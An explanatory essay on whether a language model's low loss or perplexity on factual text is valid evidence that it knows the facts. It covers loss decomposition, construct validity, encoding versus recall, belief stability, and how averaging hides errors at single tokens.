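# Is low loss on factual text valid evidence that a language model knows the facts?

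## What a model's loss measures, and the inference drawn from it

A language model is a program that takes the beginning of a text and gives a probability to each token that could come next. Tokens are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model's parameters, often many billions of numbers, determine how it calculates these probabilities from the text so far. Chatbots are language models with extra training.

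Developers set a model's parameters by training. In pretraining, the first and usually the longest stage, they run the model over an enormous amount of text and, at each position, adjust the parameters to give the actual next token a slightly higher probability. Nobody has to label the text, because the next token is already there to check the prediction against. Developers can later resume this next-token prediction on new documents, which is called continued pretraining. For instance, Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2026), in *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?*, took 9,171 Wikipedia pages from the pretraining text of OLMo, an open model, and trained it and two other models further on the newest revisions of those pages. Fine-tuning is a shorter, more targeted round of training, usually on examples of the behaviour a developer wants, such as questions with good answers.

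Nobody enters facts into a language model by hand. Its ability to complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris" is a by-product of predicting a lot of text about France. It therefore seems natural to judge what a model has learned by how well it predicts, and the standard measure of that is loss. Researchers often take low loss on a factual text as a sign that the model has learned the facts in it, and high loss as a sign that it has not. Whether this inference is sound depends first on what loss measures.

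### Loss and perplexity

The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. For a text of n tokens, where q(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) is the model's probability for token xᵢ given the tokens before it:

loss = −(1/n) · Σ ln q(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A token that the model predicted with certainty adds nothing to the sum. A token with an even chance adds 0.69, and a token with one chance in a hundred adds 4.61. Here is the sum for one short sentence, with invented probabilities:

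| Token | Probability | −ln(probability) |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| capital | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| of | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| France | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| is | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Paris | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| . | 0.50 | 0.69 |

The right-hand column adds up to about 10.74. Dividing by the seven tokens gives a loss of 1.53 nats per token. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, which here is about 4.6. On average, the model did as well as if it had chosen among 4.6 equally likely tokens at each step. A perplexity of 1 would mean it predicted every token with certainty.

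Only the token "Paris" states the fact, and it contributes 0.22 of the sentence's total loss of 10.74. About seven tenths of the total comes from "capital" and "France", and it would be odd to treat that loss as a sign that the model doesn't know the fact, because the sentence could have been about anything.

The choice of text also matters. Loss on the training text can fall because the model is learning the subject, or just because it is memorising the wording. Developers therefore usually measure loss on held-out text, which they keep out of training. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, put the independence of test data from training data first among the conditions for treating a test score as an estimate of how a model would do on new data from the same source.

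Nobody can work out an obscure person's birthday from other people's birthdays, so a model has no way to predict the date if it wasn't in the training data. Loss on held-out text full of new facts therefore doesn't measure how well the model learned the facts it was trained on. Measuring that requires new text about those same facts.

### The floor under the loss

Suppose a text records the tosses of a fair coin. A model that correctly assigns heads and tails a probability of 0.5 each has a loss of 0.69 nats per toss, and no model can do better in the long run. A model that wrongly assigns heads a probability of 0.8 has an expected loss of 0.92 nats per toss, which is the same 0.69 plus roughly 0.22 for the error in its probabilities.

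The same split holds for any text. Write p for the true distribution of next tokens and q for the model's:

expected loss = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

H(p) is the entropy, the unpredictability of the text itself. KL(p‖q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the model's distribution q matches the true distribution p and positive otherwise. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) explains it as the extra bits needed to encode text from p with a code designed for q. Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, prove for whole documents that the loss is the sum of the entropy and the divergence. The divergence is the average of ln p − ln q and the loss is the average of −ln q, so subtracting the divergence from the loss cancels the q terms and leaves the average of −ln p, which is the entropy. Training can reduce the divergence but not the entropy,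 so no model's loss can fall below the entropy, however much the model knows.

The floor seems to be most of what is left. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, estimated it for web pages from August 2026 by fitting curves to the losses of five model families and extrapolating. They work per byte of text, because different models cut text into different tokens. Their best estimate is 0.317 nats per byte, with a range from 0.260 to 0.334. The best model that they tested, DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, had a loss of 0.334. On the central estimate, then, about 95 per cent of that model's loss is unpredictability in the text, and on the lowest estimate still 78 per cent. (The top of the range is simply DeepSeek's own loss, since a floor cannot lie above a loss that some model has already reached.)

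The floor differs from text to text. In the same measurements, Qwen2.5-72B had a loss of 0.395 on the 2026 pages and 0.479 on web text from 2019. The model came out in 2024, so it cannot have learned more about the events of 2026 than about those of 2019. The newer pages must have been easier to predict for some other reason. Comparing raw losses on two texts is therefore a poor way to tell which text's facts a model has learned.

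*A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) points out that the loss on a single word does not show how much of it is the inherent floor and how much is the model's error. Separating the two requires asking people how predictable the word was. "Capital" had a loss of 4.61 nats in the table above, but that number alone does not show whether a better model would have had a lower loss.

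Even the excess above the floor measures more than factual errors. A model is well calibrated if, for example, its 70 per cent predictions come true 70 per cent of the time. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues show that for such a model, the excess equals the information about the next token that is in the context but that the model does not use. A wrong date, a missed rhyme and a missed closing bracket all add to it.

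There is a theoretical case for trusting low loss all the same. Cao and Vempala consider what they call a distinguisher, a program that looks at a prompt and the next k tokens and returns yes or no. It might check whether a sentence names the right capital. Its advantage is the average difference between how often it returns yes on the model's continuations and on the real ones. If ε is the model's excess loss per token, they show that

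advantage ≤ √(k · ε / 2)

If a model had no excess loss, no such check could tell its output from the real text. A model that named false capitals where the text had true ones would fail the check, so loss at the floor would be strong evidence that a model knows the facts, at least for text like the training text. But the guarantee is weak at the losses models actually reach. DeepSeek's estimated excess is about 0.016 nats per byte, or 0.066 per token at the rule-of-thumb rate of four bytes to a token. By the formula, a check on a five-token answer could then have an advantage of up to about 0.4. The estimated excess is also an average over every position in the text, and most positions state no fact.

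### When a score counts as evidence

Psychologists cannot observe intelligence or perseverance directly, so they have to ask whether a test score supports claims about the trait, a question of construct validity. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) apply this concept to language models and define it as the degree to which a score provides evidence for claims about the thing of interest. They reviewed 445 benchmarks (standard tests for language models) and found that 53.4 per cent of the articles presented any evidence of validity.

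In practice, a score is valid evidence for a claim if we can rule out other explanations for the score. A pupil who gets full marks in geography may know geography or may have seen the exam paper in advance, and the mark is the same either way. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) includes this test in a rubric for grading studies. For a study to get the top grade on construct validity, the researchers must, among other things, have ruled out or at least addressed explanations such as pattern matching and memorisation.

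Freiesleben and Zezulka write the general form of the argument as M ∧ A → I, meaning that a measurement M supports an inference I only together with added assumptions A. They borrow the image of a bridge whose spans are the steps of the argument. If one span fails, the whole argument may be invalid.

Low scores need to be interpreted as carefully as high ones. Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, in which researchers submitted 160 models to predict how teenagers' lives would turn out, using survey data from more than 4,200 families. The best score for school grades was 0.19, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. The low scores could mean that life outcomes are unpredictable, but they could also result from having too few families or from a survey that left out important factors.

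Loss can meet this standard when researchers design the experiment around it. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained small models on biographies of invented people, each with six attributes such as a birthplace and an employer. They measured loss only on the tokens that state an attribute. For each person, they kept some sentence patterns out of training and tested on those, so the models could not do well by remembering the wording. No attribute followed from any other, so the models could not reach the right answers by reasoning.

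Because they had generated the data themselves, they could also calculate a baseline, the loss of an ideal model that has learned how common each birthplace is but not who was born where. That loss equals the entropy of the attribute values. With a hundred equally common birthplaces, it would be ln 100, or 4.61 nats for each birthplace. A model with a lower loss must have learned something about individuals. In training, the loss dropped quickly to the baseline, stayed there for a while, and only then went below it. The model was learning during the first drop, but it learned no facts about any particular person, and someone who saw only that the loss was falling could not have known this.

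### The inference in four premises

Ordinary text offers none of these controls. Nobody knows the right baseline for a Wikipedia article, and many of its facts are guessable from the rest of the page. Anyone who reads knowledge off the loss there is relying on some or all of these premises:

1. Low average loss on a text means low loss on its fact tokens.
2. Low loss on the fact tokens comes from the stored fact and not from a shortcut, meaning a way of predicting the right token that does not depend on having learned the fact.
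3. A model can recall a fact stored in this way and use it in other contexts.
4. The converse, which safety work uses: high loss means that the knowledge is absent.

The first three premises lead from low loss to knowledge, meaning recall that holds up when the question changes. In the sentence about Paris, premise 1 is the step from a loss of 1.53 on the whole sentence to a low loss on "Paris". Premise 2 is that the 0.80 does not come merely from "Paris" being a common word in texts about France. Premise 3 is the step from finishing this sentence to answering "Which country has its seat of government in Paris?"

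Some researchers avoid the first step by scoring the fact tokens directly. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) tracks the log-probability of the target words alone, and *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) still tracks it, along with accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The inference still depends on the other two steps, and the 2024 results give some reason to doubt the step to other contexts. Right after a model trained on a new fact, the log-probability rose most on tests of memorisation, less on tests that reworded the fact, and least on tests that required combining facts.

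Premise 4 requires that a model which knows a fact will always show low loss on it. This could be false even if the other three premises were true. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025), for example, treats higher loss on biology articles as a sign that its method removed biological knowledge from a model, but warns that loss is a proxy and may not conclusively show that a dangerous capability is gone.

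Developers who add facts by continued pretraining rely on the inference from low loss to knowledge. Mousavi and colleagues say the working assumption in that field is that lower perplexity reflects facts successfully acquired or revised. Developers who edit a single fact rely on the later part of the inference whenever they count a raised probability as success, and developers who remove facts assume that high loss means the fact is absent.

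## What it means for a model to know a fact

Words like "knowledge" and "recall" can refer to different abilities, and a model may have one without the others. A single fact is enough to show the differences. In 1985, three former members of the Scottish band Friends Again formed Love and Money with the bassist Bobby Paterson. Wikipedia has a page on the group, so most large models have probably trained on it. What would it take for a model to know who the bassist was?

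Researchers have often counted a model as knowing a fact if it could complete a sentence stating that fact, such as "The capital of Germany is __". But a model could also complete the sentence because it has memorised the page. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (Prashanth, Deng and colleagues, 2024) counts a passage as memorised if the model, given the passage's first 32 tokens, produces the next 32 exactly. This tests only wording. A model that wrote "plus Bobby Paterson on bass" where Wikipedia has something slightly different would fail, even though it names the right man.

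A model can even continue a passage correctly without having seen it. Some of the passages that Prashanth and colleagues studied were repeated phrases or rising number sequences, which anyone could continue after spotting the pattern. Prashanth and colleagues confirm that models are far more likely to memorise passages with low perplexity, but among passages with many copies in the training data, memorised and unmemorised passages had nearly the same perplexity.

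### Encoding and recall

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can produce a fact, regardless of exact wording, first in the setting where it probably learned the fact and then in other settings.

For the first part, they show the model the opening of the Wikipedia page, stopping just before the bassist's name, and have it complete the sentence. They also try the same passage with a direct question at the end, because chatbots are trained so heavily to answer questions that they may continue an unfinished sentence in some other plausible way. For the second part, they drop the passage and ask four questions. In two, they ask for the bassist, once in words close to Wikipedia's and once casually. In the other two, they give Paterson's name and ask for the band, again in both styles.

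The model answers each question q eight times, and another model grades the answers. Vague or partly correct answers don't count, so the grade is

g(q) = correct / (correct + incorrect)

Three right answers, one wrong one and four vague ones make a grade of 0.75. Write E for the two tests with the passage and Q for the four questions without it. The definitions are then:

encoded: g(q) > 0.5 for at least one q in E

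known: g(q) > 0.5 for every q in Q

Here is how this might go for Bobby Paterson, with invented results:

| Test | Set | Correct answers out of 8 | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete the passage | E | 3 | 0.375 |
| Passage, then a question | E | 6 | 0.75 |
| Who was the bassist? (Wikipedia's wording) | Q | 7 | 0.875 |
| Who was the bassist? (casual wording) | Q | 6 | 0.75 |
| Which band did Paterson form? (Wikipedia's wording) | Q | 5 | 0.625 |
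| Which band did Paterson form? (casual wording) | Q | 3 | 0.375 |

This model encodes the fact, thanks to the second row. It doesn't know the fact, because of the last row.

The first definition uses "at least one" because a single success shows that the information is somewhere in the parameters. The model couldn't have copied the name from the passage, and the name is hard to guess. A failure shows much less, since the model may just have continued the sentence differently. But a model that knows the fact should still answer correctly when the question changes, so a single failure is enough to rule out knowledge.

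Many models can write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Calderon and colleagues turn this off in the encoding tests, because a model might otherwise work out an answer that it never stored. In their example, a model could work out that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club by reasoning that the band came from Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a famous Manchester club where new bands played. They measure knowledge both with and without reasoning.

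The completion test is close to a measurement of loss. The model's responses are sampled at random, so each token appears about as often as the probability the model assigns to it. The share of responses that give exactly "Bobby Paterson" should therefore be near the product of the probabilities of the name's tokens, though the match is not exact because the researchers also instruct the model to answer briefly. That product is e^(−L), where L is the sum of the tokens' losses, and it is above a half when L is below ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Low loss on the name in the original passage is thus good evidence of encoding in this sense. High loss is weaker evidence against encoding, because the grader might also accept "Robert Paterson", and any probability the model assigns to that answer leaves less for the exact wording.

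Calderon and colleagues sampled answers instead of calculating losses, partly because most commercial models don't provide token probabilities and partly because probabilities are awkward to define for answers of several tokens.

### How much models encode and how much they know

Their benchmark, WikiProfile, has 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages. Each fact has ten questions: the six above and multiple-choice versions of the last four. The researchers had Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro select the facts and write the questions, with instructions to avoid answers that are easy to guess or likely to change. They discarded a fact if a web search found more than one possible answer to any of its questions. They then ran 13 models with and without reasoning, collecting about 4.5 million responses.

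The table gives the results for four of the models, in per cent of facts:

| | Gemini-3-Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma3-27B | Gemma3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded, known without reasoning | 72.2 | 61.6 | 36.2 | 0.9 |
| Encoded, known only with reasoning | 14.9 | 21.5 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
| Encoded, not known even with reasoning | 10.9 | 12.2 | 31.6 | 13.0 |
| Not encoded, but known with reasoning | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
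| Neither encoded nor known | 1.6 | 4.0 | 23.1 | 85.2 |

GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of them. In the models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts that they had encoded but did not know directly. The smallest model in Gemma3, a family of smaller open models, encoded only about 14 per cent of the facts. This means that few of the answers can be easy to guess, though a larger model might guess better.

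Rare facts were the hardest to recall. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 99.5 per cent of the facts from the most-visited fifth of pages and 94.5 per cent of those from the least-visited fifth. Without reasoning, it could recall 84.6 per cent of the encoded facts in the popular group but only 63.3 per cent in the rare one. Rewording the questions made no significant difference for any model, but reversing them reduced recall, a weakness known as the reversal curse. GPT-5 could name the second entity from the first for 82.9 per cent of encoded facts, and the first from the second for 74 per cent.

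I would not take the whole gap between encoding and knowledge at face value, however.

The definitions account for part of the gap between encoding and knowing. A model encodes a fact if it passes either of two tests, but knows it only if it passes all four tests of knowledge. If it passed each test independently with a probability of 0.9, it would encode 99 per cent of facts and know 66 per cent, even if completing a passage and answering a question were equally hard. Real results for the same fact are not independent, which makes the effect smaller. Still, the larger models failed in both directions on only 15 to 30 per cent of the facts they did not know. A model that does not "know" a fact can often name the band given the bassist, or the bassist given the band, but not both.

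The benchmark is also fairly narrow. All its facts come from Wikipedia and take a single step to state, and the questions vary only in phrasing and direction. A model graded the responses, although a second grader, based on GPT-5, agreed with it on 98.2 per cent of a sample of 4,160. The 13 models date from early 2026 or before, so newer ones may have a smaller gap. Because the definitions are behavioural, "not encoded" means only that two tests failed to bring the fact out, and Calderon and colleagues accept that these tests may miss some encoded facts.

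### Belief, justification and use

On the traditional philosophical analysis, someone knows a claim if it is true, they believe it and they are justified in believing it. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) tests the belief condition on language models by treating belief as a probability, as Bayesian philosophers do. On this view, irrelevant evidence should not change a belief, but the models' confidence and accuracy dropped when they received such evidence.

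The probability a language model gives to a word is different from the probability that a claim is true. For example, a good model gives a high probability to "flat" after "Flat-earthers believe that the Earth is", even though the Earth is not flat. So even if belief is a probability, low loss on "Bobby Paterson" does not by itself show a strong belief that Paterson was the bassist.

Even a good estimate of how likely a model takes a claim to be leaves something out. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, give the example of a model that believes Oslo is in Norway but also finds it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden. Its belief about Oslo is more fragile than an equally strong belief that Paris is in France. They define the stability of a belief P as

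γ(P) = the share of other statements x for which Pr(P | x) > t

where x runs over everything that the model does not disbelieve, and t is the threshold for belief. They estimated these probabilities in 12 models with probes, small classifiers that read information from a model's internal activations. In all three subject areas, the probability of a claim on its own explained less than half of the variation in its stability. Some of the rest could be measurement error. But when they compared beliefs of equal probability, the less stable ones moved more on average under repeated challenge in 83.3 per cent of the combinations of model and subject.

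*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four requirements for calling a model's internal representation a belief, each a matter of degree. The representation should be accurate on questions where we would expect the model to be right. It should be coherent, so that a model that accepts "Paterson was the bassist" also accepts a rewording and rejects the negation. It should be uniform, encoding truth the same way whether the subject is bands or cities. Finally, the model should use the representation to produce its output.

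Some sceptics think a language model cannot believe anything because it only predicts the next token. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses a system's goal with its means of reaching it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet we track the truth at least some of the time. Tracking the truth could likewise be a good way to predict text. This reply shows only that models could have beliefs. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein 2026) examines whether they do by considering both internal representations and dispositions to act, and loss on a text measures neither directly.

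Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, defines tacit knowledge by what causes a network's answers, without requiring belief. A network has tacit knowledge of a fact if a common mechanism produces all its answers about that fact, so that the same part of the network handles both "Who was the bassist?" and a reworded version. A network that has memorised each question and answer separately merely conforms to the fact, even if every answer is right. Budding's main evidence that some models have tacit knowledge, which Budding calls preliminary, comes from editing experiments in which changing one stored association also changed the answers to related prompts.

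*The Polite Liar* (2025) takes a loose approach, leaving aside whether models know anything. It considers whether people receive a model's output as a knowledge claim and whether the model has the evidence to support it. If a chatbot says a delivery will arrive on Tuesday without access to the tracking data, its claim is unjustified, regardless of what its parameters contain. This standard is sensible for judging chatbots but offers little help in deciding what a model has learned.

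### Three hard cases

Suppose a model completes the Wikipedia passage correctly every time but fails all four questions about Paterson. This is knowledge by the fill-in-the-blank test. Calderon and colleagues count it as encoding without knowledge, and Budding does not count a separately memorised sentence as even tacit knowledge. The model's loss on the passage could be as low as that of a model that answers every question about the band, so low loss on the passage is evidence only of encoding.

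A lucky guess is harder to classify. According to the same Wikipedia page, Love and Money formed in Glasgow. A model that has learned only that the group is Scottish might answer "Glasgow" every time, because many Scottish bands come from there. Its answer is true, confident and stable under rewording, and its loss on "Glasgow" is low. The formula for encoding does not exclude such guesses, so Calderon and colleagues have to remove guessable answers before testing.

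Philosophers have long held that a belief that is true by accident is not knowledge. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) applies Ernest Sosa's version of this idea to language models. In Sosa's terms, a performance is accurate if it succeeds, and apt only if it succeeds through competence. The answer "Glasgow" is accurate but doesn't show competence about this band. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, similarly argues that a sentence reporting 3.2 mg of lead in a sample is well supported if it comes from a calibrated instrument, but poorly supported if a model produces it because such numbers are common in lab reports. By that standard, a model that learned Paterson's name from Wikipedia has better support than one that guesses, as long as what it learned still reflects the editors' checking. Low loss cannot distinguish learning from guessing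 without some control for guessing.

The last case is a fact that a model produces only after reasoning, as GPT-5 did for 21.5 per cent of the facts. Calderon and colleagues think that the model mostly had these facts stored and needed help finding them. Reasoning made the answers of models like GPT-5 more consistent, which would be strange if it only produced a wider range of guesses. It also recovered far more of the encoded facts than of the others, of which it recovered 5 to 20 per cent. They admit that a model deriving its answers from other facts would show some of the same pattern, but derivation seems unnecessary for facts this simple. On the traditional analysis, a derived answer might even be better justified than a recalled one. Either way, loss on an answer given straight after the question could be high for a fact that the model can produce a few sentences later, so high loss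 does not prove that the model doesn't know the fact.

Loss is better evidence of knowledge when researchers measure it on the answer in several wordings and in both directions. Consistently low values, with guessing ruled out, would support knowledge in the sense of Calderon and colleagues. Zucchet and colleagues' use of held-out sentence patterns for invented biographies partly meets this standard. No loss measurement can establish tacit knowledge in Budding's sense, because a network with one mechanism for Bobby Paterson and a network with a long list of memorised answers could give identical probabilities on every test text. Researchers can tell the two apart by changing something inside each network and seeing which answers change.

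## Why a low average can hide an error on the fact itself

According to premise 1, a model with low average loss on a text also has low loss on the tokens that state its facts. Suppose a passage has 50 tokens and only one of them states the fact, say a birthplace. The table compares three models:

| Probability of the fact token | Probability of each other token | Perplexity of the passage |
|---|---|---|
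| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.11 |
| 0.01 | 0.9 | 1.22 |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 1.22 |

The second model will almost certainly name the wrong town, but its perplexity is still very low. The third model gets the town right and is slightly worse at everything else. Both have a perplexity of 1.22, so a reader cannot tell them apart from perplexity alone.

Only an extremely low average loss guarantees that the model gave every token a high probability. A token's loss is never negative, so in a passage of n tokens, no token's loss can exceed n times the average. The average over a 50-token passage would have to be at most ln 2 / 50, or about 0.014 nats, to guarantee that every token had a probability of at least a half. Real averages are much higher. DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base's loss on recent web pages, for example, was roughly 1.3 nats per token.

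### What the other tokens carry

One fact in 50 tokens is not far from the density of an encyclopedia. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, trained models to look facts up in a database, so they first had to separate the facts from the rest of Wikipedia. Their example is "Napoleon was born on August 15th, 1769 in Ajaccio, Corsica to Letizia Bonaparte". That Napoleon had a mother and was born somewhere is common knowledge, and only the date, the places and the names are specific. From about 3 billion tokens, their annotation model extracted 54.6 million such facts, or one for every 55 tokens. (A fact can take up several tokens, and the annotation model skipped some facts, so this is only a rough guide.)

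Most of the other tokens carry grammar, style or repetition. Predicting a number after "August" requires no knowledge of Napoleon. *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away* (2018) found that models predicted words like "the" from the last ten tokens alone, while more distant text affected their predictions of nouns and verbs.

A model can also lower its loss by learning which wordings are common in a text. In the artificial sentences of *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (2026), the context determines the next token at all but three positions. At those three, a model lowers its loss by learning how often each continuation appears in the training text, such as how often a possessive follows a description. In every repetition of the experiment, one model was less accurate on unfamiliar questions when trained on every token than when trained on the answers alone.

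The average loss hides changes in the loss on individual tokens. In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tracked both while training a 1.5-billion-parameter model. A typical token's loss stayed high, dropped quickly and then levelled off. These drops happened at different times, so together they produced a smooth decline in the average. The model still hadn't learned some tokens by the end of training. *Rho-1* (2024) has a category for tokens whose loss rises by more than 0.2 during training. The model's prediction of a particular fact may therefore be getting worse while the average loss falls.

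*Generating Benchmarks for Factuality Evaluation of Language Models* (2023) compares models' perplexity on Wikipedia with how often they assign a higher probability to a true statement than to false variants of it. The two measures mostly agree. But GPT-J-6B had a slightly lower perplexity than OPT-66B (7.4 against 7.6) and was also less accurate (53.5 per cent against 57.7 per cent). So average loss is a reasonable guide to which of two models knows more only when their perplexities are far apart.

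*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in text that models wrote. Models fine-tuned with differential privacy, which limits the influence of any single training example, often wrote text with lower perplexity but more factual errors. This is weaker evidence against premise 1 because each model was scored on different text.

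### One wrong bit in a long copy

Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, prove that an error can disappear almost completely into an average. They use a task where mistakes are easy to define: a model reads a string of bits, followed by a stop symbol, and has to write out the same string. Suppose the model can copy some endless string α correctly up to any length, always giving the right bit a probability of at least 1 − γ. Then for any margin ε, however small, there is a length beyond which the model fails to copy some other string β, even though

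loss on β < −ln(1 − γ) + ε

The first term on the right is the highest loss the model could have on α. The failed copy can therefore look almost as good as the correct one.

The proof constructs β by flipping one bit of α. It relies on a theorem about transformers, the type of network behind most language models, from *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (Pasten, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025). By this theorem, a transformer's output changes by more than a given amount only if at least a certain fraction of the prompt changes, not counting the last token. In a long enough string, one bit is less than that fraction, so the model responds to β almost as it would to α and writes out α, which is wrong at the flipped bit. The loss on that bit may be large, but the average divides it by the length of the string. For example, if a model gives the flipped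 bit a probability of 0.01 and the other 999 bits 0.99 each, its average loss is 0.015 nats per bit, compared with 0.010 without the error.

The theorem needs several assumptions. The numbers that encode each token's position must stay within fixed bounds however long the text gets, which Veličković and colleagues say is true of most methods in common use. The model must always write its most probable token, and no probability may be so close to zero that its loss is unbounded. The most demanding assumption is that the model copies one string confidently at every length. Real models can read only a limited length of text, and the theorem could take effect only beyond that limit.

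Veličković and colleagues tested the prediction on a small transformer trained to copy and on Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google. They used a row of 0s as α and the same row with a 1 at the end as β. As the rows got longer, the probability of copying the 0s stayed high at most lengths, but the probability of copying the final 1 collapsed. The losses on the two strings converged. The Gemma results were noisy, partly because the model counts poorly and sometimes predicted a line break or the end of its turn too early, but the overall trends matched the theory.

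This theorem is about copying bits. The model is given the whole string and doesn't need to recall anything, so the theorem doesn't prove that models get facts wrong in texts with low loss. But the same arithmetic applies to facts, since one wrong fact also adds less to the average loss as the text gets longer. Suppose editors correct a single figure on a long Wikipedia page. A model that still predicts the old figure could have almost the same average loss on the new page as on the old one.

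### When the more accurate model has the higher loss

Averaging over many tokens is only part of the problem. Loss depends on a model's confidence as well as its accuracy, and Veličković and colleagues work out the consequences for yes-or-no questions. If a model is right with frequency a and always gives its chosen answer a probability of 1 − γ, then

loss = −a · ln(1 − γ) − (1 − a) · ln γ

A model that is right 90 per cent of the time, with a confidence of 0.9, is well calibrated and has a loss of 0.325. A model that is right 92 per cent of the time with a confidence of 0.99 has a loss of 0.378. The second model is more accurate but has a higher loss, because its rare mistakes add so much to the average.

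To find the accuracy at which the two would tie, set their losses equal. If L is the first model's loss and the second has a confidence of 1 − γ′, the second needs an accuracy of

a′ = (L + ln γ′) / (ln γ′ − ln(1 − γ′))

Here the break-even accuracy is 93.1 per cent. Veličković and colleagues plot such break-even points as iso-perplexity curves, and a model below the curve has the higher perplexity even if it is more accurate. Low confidence can also give the more accurate model a higher loss. A model with 90 per cent accuracy and a confidence of 0.6 has a loss of 0.551, compared with 0.500 for a model with 80 per cent accuracy and a confidence of 0.8.

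A real model's confidence varies from answer to answer, so Veličković and colleagues also ran an experiment. They trained a transformer to tell whether a string of up to 16 bits contains an odd number of ones, saving a copy every 100 steps. On new strings of similar length, copies with lower loss were usually more accurate, and the correlation between loss and accuracy was −0.94. On strings of 128 bits, the correlation was positive, and the most accurate copy had one of the highest losses. The formula applies to any yes-or-no questions, including factual ones, although parity isn't a fact about the world either.

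### Long texts and reweighted perplexity

An average hides errors most easily in long documents. *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* (2024) found that Llama 2, which can only handle 4,096 tokens, had a perplexity comparable to that of models built for much longer texts. Developers had often cited low perplexity on long texts as proof that they had successfully extended the amount of text a model can read.

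Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, traced the problem to which tokens perplexity is measured on. In one of their tests, a model has to find a number in a long list and state it in a sentence that mostly repeats the question. The model's accuracy was closely related to its perplexity on the number itself, but almost unrelated to its perplexity on the rest of the sentence.

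Ordinary text doesn't come with its answers marked, so Fang and colleagues use a strong model to find the tokens that depend on distant text. For each token x, they calculate

gain(x) = ln P(x | all the preceding text) − ln P(x | the last K tokens)

In their main experiments, K is 4,096. They keep a token if its gain is above 2, meaning that the distant text made it more than seven times as likely, and if its probability given the full text is above about 0.135. The second condition removes tokens that are hard to predict even with the full text. Their measure, LongPPL, is the perplexity on the remaining tokens, all weighted equally. In a collection of government reports, fewer than 10 per cent of tokens had a gain above 2.

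Lower perplexity should go with higher scores on tests of long-text ability, so a good measure should have a correlation close to −1 with those scores. Across a range of models, the correlations for three such tests were as follows.

| | LongBench | LongEval | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary perplexity | −0.11 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| LongPPL | −0.96 | −0.86 | −0.84 |

Giving such tokens more weight during training also helped. In one setting, accuracy on LongEval after 100 steps was 46 per cent with the extra weight and 24 per cent without it. *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (Qiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses LongPPL to predict how much a model will gain from more training on long texts.

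Ordinary perplexity can track performance on long texts. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) describes experiments where it did so across several extended versions of a single base model. Averages may work better when the models being compared are otherwise similar. LongPPL can also do worse than ordinary perplexity. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) compared ways of writing out reasoning in short texts and found rank correlations of 0.60 and 0.62 for LongPPL, against 0.82 for ordinary perplexity.

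For stored facts, LongPPL would often select the wrong tokens. A model that has learned the capital of France can predict "Paris" from the sentence alone, so the distant text adds little and LongPPL leaves the token out. A test of stored facts can still follow Fang and colleagues in scoring the tokens that depend on the ability being tested.

### The correct text up to each token

Researchers calculate the loss on a text by teacher forcing, which means giving the model the correct preceding tokens at every position, even where it would have written something else. *Generalization in Generation* (2019) points out that this follows from the chain rule of probability, which gives the probability of a text as the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. The total loss on an answer therefore shows how likely the model is to write it, as with Bobby Paterson's name,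 but the average can mislead. Suppose the model gives the first token of a ten-token answer a probability of 0.05, and each of the others 0.99 once the correct beginning is in place. The average loss is 0.31 nats, a perplexity of 1.36, but the model will write the full answer less than 5 per cent of the time. The later tokens of a name are often this easy to predict. *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* (2023) found that the pieces of a word after the first end up with low loss.

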